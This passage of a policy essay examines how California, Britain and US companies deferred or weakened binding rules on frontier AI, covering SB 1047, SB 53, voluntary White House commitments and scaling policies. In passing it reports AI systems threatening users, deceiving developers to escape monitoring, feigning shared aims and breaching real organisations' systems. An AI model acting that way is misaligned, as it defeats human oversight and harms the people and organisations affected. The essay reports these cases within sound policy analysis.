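Drafters could reduce the problem by writing a narrower ban. Congress could have barred the FAA from applying passenger safety rules before a set date while letting it propose and finish them. The rules would then have taken effect when the ban ended, unless Congress voted to extend it, and members could have read the rules before voting to postpone them.

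## California and Britain, where legislation on advanced AI was put off

California and Britain both put off regulating the most advanced AI models in 2024. Neither was under a ban like the one Congress placed on the Federal Aviation Administration, which barred the agency from writing passenger safety rules. Leaders in both places accepted that binding rules were needed but said more work had to come first. Without further action, neither place would have such rules. California passed a law a year later, but Britain still has none.

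### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 that May, according to Bustamante. In August Wiener amended it on industry's advice, removing a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then approved the amended bill 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9.

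The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, or mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down quickly. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's detailed rules.

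### A veto with a promise attached

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, giving three main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. It ignored how people used a model, so even basic functions would have faced strict standards if a large system performed them. It also was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

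But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also said that states had a role in regulating these risks. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published the same day, the California Governor's Office named three experts to study the question and promised that Newsom would work with legislators on it in their next session. Those promises made the veto a deferral rather than a plain rejection, although nothing obliged him to sign a later bill.

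Newsom's doubts about the threshold looked justified less than four months after the veto, when the cheap DeepSeek model that Winter and Bullock cite appeared. From 2027, a state agency could have revised SB 1047's computing threshold but not its cost threshold. Winter and Bullock note that earlier versions of the bill had no cost threshold, and think legislators probably added it to reassure start-ups.

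### The experts' report

The three experts were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it called for legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models.

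The report accepts evidence other than past harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what one would do, and it draws on simulations and the history of other technologies. Researchers had warned about computer security long before 1988, when the Morris worm, a student's experimental program, spread to between 5% and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Governments responded to individual incidents without changing the underlying design, and the weaknesses became too entrenched to remove.

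The experts also described what had changed since the veto. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

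The months of waiting did produce relevant information, as the argument for option value predicts, but it came from companies' own tests. SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests and keep the results, so California could have learned the same things with the law in force, while depending less on what companies chose to publish.

### The dispute over evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counts Newsom's veto among several prominent calls to base AI policy on evidence. Another was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, and sixteen others. They argued that if policymakers want "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks in question should meet a high standard.

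Casper and colleagues are concerned that the companies a rule would restrain hold much of the evidence, though they do not object to evidence itself. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. If a government waits for proof before regulating, companies can prolong the delay by disclosing little.

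Some risks also cause no smaller harms before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of that record. Even a regulator that invites evidence may get a slanted selection. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, describes the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material.

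The argument distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because governments come to understand the risk through duties to document, test and report. They list fifteen process measures, including registering models and protecting whistleblowers.

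Most of SB 1047 was process regulation by this definition, and its main substantive rule was the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. California governors can veto individual items only in spending bills, so Newsom had to accept or reject the whole bill. On this view, he was entitled to doubt the ban, but that doubt didn't justify giving up the reporting duties.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (July 2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues took a position much closer to this than the 2024 article suggests. They wrote that policy should be informed by evidence but should also help to generate it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to look for ways of producing evidence faster. Both groups would therefore require more disclosure now, but they still differ over how much proof a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release.

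That difference matters because a politician can easily take up the demand for evidence and neglect the measures that would produce it. The 2024 article proposed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on how much AI adds to existing risks. Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague" and say that earlier work had arguably met them already. The FAA's readiness indicators for spaceflight had the same defect.

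Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for leaving out the business affiliations of five of its authors, including Li. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have had that information, but it does not settle whether the argument is right. The report that Li later co-led also recommended new duties for AI companies.

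Critics of process rules fear that such rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded elected officials to act, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A stronger objection is that reporting duties often produce less information than legislators expect. The California report cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It also describes a New York law that let companies decide whether they were covered, and few published anything.

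### What returned in SB 53 and what did not

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. He added requirements to publish safety plans in July, the month after the final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which says the report "perhaps gave the green light". The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

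The table compares the final texts, using AGORA's copies of *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
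| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down promptly | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; developers state how far outside evaluators were involved |
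| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Only employees responsible for the most serious safety risks |
| Data centres | Identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
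| Supervision | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This includes models that have not been released to the public.

The two bills differ most in who decides whether a model is safe enough. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable and that releasing the model broke the law. Under SB 53, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment and follow its own safety plan, and it can legally release the model if the plan allows it. If the plan forbids the release, the developer can change the plan, provided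 that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The maximum penalty is also much smaller under SB 53. For a model trained with $200 million worth of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first serious violation and $60 million for a second. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

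These changes are hard to reconcile with the reasons Newsom gave for the veto. He had objected that SB 1047 looked only at large models and ignored how people used them, but SB 53 does the same. In the veto message, he named no particular duty that he wanted removed, yet the duties are what changed. Most likely, he found SB 1047 too demanding. He may also have taken the risk more seriously after reading the experts' report, but that would probably have made him accept stricter duties than before.

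SB 53 also did not follow the experts closely on thresholds. They advised against relying on training computation alone, because methods improve quickly, so less computation can produce the same capability. They also warned that limits based on a company's size could miss small but influential developers. SB 53 combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold. It drops the cost figure that Winter and Bullock criticised, but it would probably still have missed DeepSeek's model. If the threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million to reach, the $6 million or less that DeepSeek apparently spent on its final training run would buy at most about 6% of the required computation.

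The new law, SB 53, is also harder to update in one respect. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the computing thresholds every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the Legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but its first year has produced little official evidence of how well it works. Incident reports and whistleblower complaints are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summaries of these are due from 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the Department of Technology's first recommendations.

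In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that this model did not need the safeguards. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can take such a dispute to court. The law requires developers to publish their frameworks, but a vague framework is harder to enforce than a precise one.

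SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was reported to have been physically hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, or when Claude models breached real organisations during security tests. Both episodes may therefore have fallen outside the duty to report. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover them, because it included behaviour that no user had requested if that behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

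The delay itself left few permanent gaps. SB 53 requires a developer's safety plan to cover all its frontier models, including those trained before 2026, so it has nothing like the European exemption for older hiring tools. Californians' losses lasting more than a year came from the duties that SB 53 left out, above all independent audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### Britain's principles and its missing bill

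In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government decided to manage AI without a new statute. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. Existing regulators would apply them with the powers they already had. The government expected to introduce, "when parliamentary time allows", a legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles.

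This works reasonably well for a medical device or a lending tool, because a regulator is already responsible for it, but less well for a company training a general-purpose model it has not yet sold. In February 2024 the government accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, once people understood the risks better.

Labour promised to move faster, and its 2024 manifesto proposed binding regulation for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In July, after Labour won the election, the King's Speech setting out the government's programme said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the list of planned bills did not include one on AI. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within a year.

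The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed their AI bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month, Casper and colleagues still thought a draft might appear within a few months. By June, the Guardian reported, ministers were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. This tied a few duties for a handful of developers to a bitter dispute between technology companies and the creative industries.

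In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded on 30 November in a statement that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He urged governments to agree that people must always remain in control of AI, and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British bill.

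This order is defensible. Most leading developers are based abroad, so a British law might lead some of them to withhold their models from Britain, and common rules would be easier for companies to follow. But whether the condition is met now depends on other governments, including some that oppose new regulation. Even a successful compact would not itself bind companies, so Parliament would still have to pass a bill. The subjects Burnham wants it to cover include disclosure of risks and incidents, on which California has already legislated.

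Since 2023, British ministers have given several reasons for waiting: regulators needed experience, the risks were poorly understood, American policy was changing, and now other countries have to agree. Each was plausible when they gave it. But only Kyle set a clear deadline, and missing it had no legal consequence.

### What the AI Security Institute can require

Britain has done more to prepare for advanced AI than to legislate on it. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, studies safeguards and advises the government. Winter and Bullock note that it shares the results of pre-release tests with its American counterpart, and that the two have tested models jointly.

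The institute depends on developers' consent because no statute gives it powers over them. It can ask for early access to a model and warn a developer or ministers about what it finds, but it cannot demand access, require a developer to fix a fault, delay a release or impose a fine. If a company refuses, the institute can test only what any other customer can use. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that Britain had adopted only one of their fifteen measures, the institute itself.

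Kyle had planned to make developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. That would have been a modest process rule that the institute could have begun using at once. California's developers, by contrast, have legal duties, but Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments generally have the capacity to handle and use detailed confidential reports.

### Why only California passed a law

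The California Legislature started its second attempt with a text that both chambers had already approved. SB 53 reused the 10^26 threshold, the requirement to publish a safety plan and the proposed public computing cluster, so legislators could concentrate on what to remove. The British government never published a draft of its own. In May 2024 the House of Lords passed a private member's bill by the Conservative peer Chris Holmes that would have created an AI authority, but the bill evidently needed the government's support to become law, and it lapsed when Parliament closed for the election.

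California also had a sponsor, Wiener, who could introduce another bill without the governor's permission, find a majority and leave Newsom to sign it or explain a second veto. Three outside groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised on the day of the veto to keep working on legislation, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The last two later sponsored SB 53. In Britain the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, so the ministers who had promised the bill could also postpone it by doing nothing.

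Deadlines probably mattered less, because Newsom had promised only to work with legislators in the next session, and no law required them to pass a bill by the end of it. Still, the experts reported in June, which gave Wiener time to amend SB 53 before the Legislature finished in September. Even the California Chamber of Commerce, which welcomed the veto, expected work on new standards in 2025 (CalChamber, 2024).

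Weakening the rule was probably necessary to get Newsom's signature, but it made little difference to the Senate vote, which was 30 to 9 for the final text in 2024 and 29 to 8 in 2025. Some industry groups also remained opposed. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, but the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. Britain's experience suggests that proposing a light rule is not enough to get it enacted, since Labour had promised little more than to make existing commitments binding and legislation was still put off.

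American politics pushed the two governments in opposite directions. Newsom released the experts' report while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws, Governor Newsom taps the* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the report as a contrast with the president. British ministers had reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over AI companies, most of which are American. California also had more power over those companies because 32 of the 50 leading AI firms were based there.

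With only two cases, nobody can be certain which of these differences was decisive. The sponsor's independence looks the most important, because it meant the person who had put off the rule could not stop others from bringing it back. British supporters of a bill can copy California's text and accept its weaker duties, but they still need ministers to give the bill time in Parliament.

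## Company commitments made in place of law

Britain's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only because developers let it. The United States has also relied on developers' consent. President Biden in 2023 and President Trump in 2026 each announced safety promises from leading AI companies when Congress had passed no binding rules for the most advanced models.

### What companies promised the White House in 2023

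In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangers ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They agreed to reward people who reported faults, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They promised to study AI's risks to society and to apply it to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

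The companies intended these promises to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the clause. The Biden administration called the promises only a first step towards binding obligations, so it was openly deferring a rule. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called them valuable but said they had to lead to regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

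The clause sets no date and does not specify who decides whether a later rule covers the same issues. California's SB 53, for example, makes safety plans compulsory but does not require watermarks, so a company could argue that the law has replaced some of the promises or none of them. If Congress never legislates, the promises nominally last indefinitely but never become enforceable.

The commitments' scope was also uncertain. The July commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". Read literally, they did not apply to a company's new model if a rival already had a more powerful one. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's best existing one.

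### Evidence on compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies had kept these promises. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. The team searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if these showed that the company had done what it promised. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

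The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores. High scores can be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated media, but many of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them market those models.

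A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and details about security could help thieves. Companies with high scores might have done the same things without promising to, so the scores can't establish that the promises changed anything. An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, summarised by Wang and colleagues, relied on answers from six of the first seven signatories. It also found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information, which makes the general picture more credible.

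The White House set up no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders had to judge compliance from what companies chose to publish about themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success, fit the kind of company making them, and require a public progress report, for instance after six months.

### Seoul and the thresholds companies set themselves

Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company agreed to publish a safety framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risks below that level. The details were due before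 the next summit, in France in early 2025.

This improved on the 2023 text by including a deadline and a consequence. But each company set its own threshold, so a company that tolerated more risk had an easier promise to keep. Companies also reported on their own progress, as OpenAI did in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), before the French summit.

### Testing agreements and the 2026 accord

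American officials have meanwhile gained access to the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the federal testing body evaluate their models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the testing body had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

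These agreements produce better evidence than a company's own account. But testing remains voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre had no permanent legal standing in May 2026. The announcement also does not mention any power to stop a release after a bad result.

Just before the announcement, press reports suggested that the Trump administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. Trump's 2 June executive order instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August (Latham & Watkins 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).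 The White House declared the framework final on 3 August but did not disclose the text, the measures it would use or the date companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is complying.

The next promises were public ones, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times'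 *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. This wording is weaker than that of the 2023 text, which treated binding rules as the next step.

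The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold their first board review by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method, so the auditors' findings may be hard to compare.

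### The five parts of an if-then commitment

Keeping an if-then commitment may mean delaying a model's deployment (Karnofsky 2024). Such a commitment needs five parts. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, had all five. It worked roughly as follows for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

1. A capability to watch for. The model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use such a weapon.
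2. A test. Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, it ran a full set of evaluations.
3. A threshold. Anthropic had to show that the model was not dangerous enough to need stronger protection. If it could not, it treated the threshold as crossed.
4. A required response. The model needed stronger protection against theft and misuse, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3. If the company could not provide this or an adequate temporary substitute, it had to hold the model back.
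5. A decision-maker. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

The commitment fails if any of these five parts fails. If each part independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is about 59%.

Anthropic's commitment worked at least once, with Claude Opus 4. Its rule about doubtful results mattered because a policy that required proof of danger would have let the company release the model without the stronger safeguards.

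Anthropic chose the capability, designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do. It could also rewrite the policy. A conditional rule in law can have the same parts, but a company that dislikes the result has to persuade a legislature or regulator to change the rule, or challenge it in court. SB 53 falls between the two, since it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them revise them.

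### Anthropic's third policy

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released on 24 February 2026, makes much of this promise depend on what other developers do.

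| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | Delay if Anthropic judges that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Protections against the most serious risks | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry, with separate plans for Anthropic |
| Future safety work | Standards to meet at each level | A public roadmap of goals, which the company can change |
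| Public evidence | Reports tied to particular models and thresholds | Regular reports on overall risk, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, tests often left the company in doubt. A model might know too much biology to be called clearly safe, yet the evidence did not show that it was dangerous. Better studies took so long that newer models appeared before they finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that its example would encourage governments to act, but the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company could not meet some of the highest standards alone, particularly security against the most capable states.

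Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing alone and an equally good one for a law that binds every developer. There is also a circular problem in the political reason, because governments had accepted companies' promises while putting off legislation, and Anthropic then cited the lack of government action as a reason to loosen its promise.

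Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". If so, governments and the public may have relied on a stronger promise than Anthropic had made.

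The third policy's reports on overall risk can cover dangers that no single threshold captures, and its outside reviewers may notice what the company missed. These changes give the public more information, but they do not replace the old pause, so a company can publish a frank account of a serious risk and still go ahead.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for competition in their own frameworks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if every tracked risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if every risk was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to high and critical and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.

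OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall danger has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase it, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. These conditions are stricter than simply matching a competitor, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

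Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. In a February 2025 revision, the company recommended security levels for models that reach these levels, but warned that Google might not adopt the measures unless other developers did too. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it watches for and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control.

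These revisions extended the policies to new dangers as well as adding exceptions, so calling them only a retreat would be unfair. But by February 2026, all three companies had a policy that made at least some protections depend on what competitors did. If each company waits for the others to stop, it's possible that none will, even when they all face the same danger.

### Rehearsal or substitute

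Supporters see these frameworks as practice for regulation. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI risks. He recommends that companies try out rough commitments early and revise them as problems appear, much as they do with products. Governments could encourage this process and learn from it, rather than having to choose between detailed rules and waiting.

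GovAI notes that company frameworks provided a basis for SB 53, New York's law on advanced AI and the EU AI Act. Companies could hardly claim that writing a safety plan was impossible when several had already published one. However, SB 53 turned the commitment to publish and follow a plan into law, but not the commitment to pause when safeguards fall short. Companies had described such a pause only on paper, so legislators had little evidence of what it would cost or how well it would work.

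Karnofsky suggests judging companies partly by how often they revise their frameworks. Anthropic does well by this measure, since the changelog in its July 2026 policy lists nine versions, five of them from that year. But a revision can improve the tests or weaken the consequences of their results, and the number of versions does not show which happened. It would be more useful to compare what the old and new policies would require the company to do about a model with the same test results.

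Critics object that companies will weaken their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Anthropic's revision supports this objection because the company gave competition as a reason, though outsiders cannot know whether it was about to face a pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that even a regulator may lose the incentive to follow through on an earlier policy. A company has more reason to abandon its policy because it also profits from going ahead.

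The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related criticism using a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause if AI systems showed signs of deception or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, yet companies have not paused. No company had made this commitment, so none broke it, and someone writing in 2020 might have chosen a poor trigger. But the example shows how a danger that once seemed a good reason to pause can become routine by the time it arrives.

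The claim that promises reduce pressure for law is harder to test. The White House chose voluntary testing in June 2026, weeks after reports that it was considering compulsory review, and the companies' existing agreements made that choice easier. But the administration already opposed new rules, and Congress might have done nothing anyway. California and New York passed laws while the promises were in force, so promises do not prevent legislation. They probably matter most to a government that is looking for a reason to wait.

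### What would make a trigger work in law

Officials' authority to respond needs to be in place before the trigger occurs. Otherwise, a test that finds a dangerous capability only starts a debate about whether to legislate. The EU AI Act's computing threshold shows that this can work. A developer whose model passes it must notify the European Commission, and no further vote is needed for that duty to apply.

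Computation is relatively easy to measure, but only a rough guide to what a model can do. A trigger based on capability needs independent testers with a legal right to examine the model. The American testing centre has neither that right nor secure independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Tom's Hardware reports that a previous director lost the job after four days because officials worried about his past work at Anthropic. If the White House can influence who runs the tests, companies may fear that a bad result is political, and the public may also suspect political influence when a model does well.

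California is considering placing independent verifiers inside AI companies to check the safety frameworks the state requires. Governor Newsom asked experts for proposals in September 2026 (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026)). This would make the evidence more reliable, as long as a company could not replace a verifier for being too strict.

The law also has to state what must happen after a positive test. If it only permits a response, as the American spaceflight law does after an accident, officials may do nothing. A stronger law would bar developers from releasing a model that crosses the threshold until the regulator has approved its safeguards. The regulator could update the tests as the science improves, but only the legislature could remove the restriction. This would keep much of the flexibility Karnofsky wants without letting companies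 change the consequence.

Legislators would still have to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear or late. Suppose testers have 60 days to examine a model but need 90 because they are short of staff. Blocking release until they finish could keep harmless models off the market, but allowing it after 60 days could let a dangerous one through. One compromise would be a limited release of the kind Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, on the developer's own servers, so that the company could withdraw the model if the last 30 days of testing went badly.

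## Agency guidance, agency delay and who can challenge them

A law can give a regulator the power to hold back a dangerous AI model, but the regulator may still choose to wait. Agencies can delay rules without a vote in the legislature. They can drop a draft rule, and they sometimes try to suspend a finished one or announce that they will not enforce it. In the United States, whether anyone can challenge such delays in court depends mostly on the duties a statute already gives the agency.

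### A reporting rule that depended on one order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent such companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), developers would have reported every quarter on the models they were training or planned to train in the next six months. They would also have described how they protected model weights from theft and what their safety tests had found, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Owners of large computing clusters would have reported the clusters' location and computing power.

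The department could have updated the technical definition of a covered model without a new law, the kind of flexibility Winter and Bullock recommend. They also note that the affected companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the reports' content and frequency.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, four months after BIS proposed the rule, and BIS dropped the proposal. It did not have to consult the public first because the rule was still a draft. The Federal Register shows that the government's information came from the survey, and the rule would have kept those answers up to date. Winter and Bullock write that the government had been collecting reports under the proposed rule, but a proposed rule binds nobody. Molk and Rowell point out that a policy that gathers information makes later decisions easier. Dropping this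 rule therefore made it harder for future officials to judge whether they need stronger rules.

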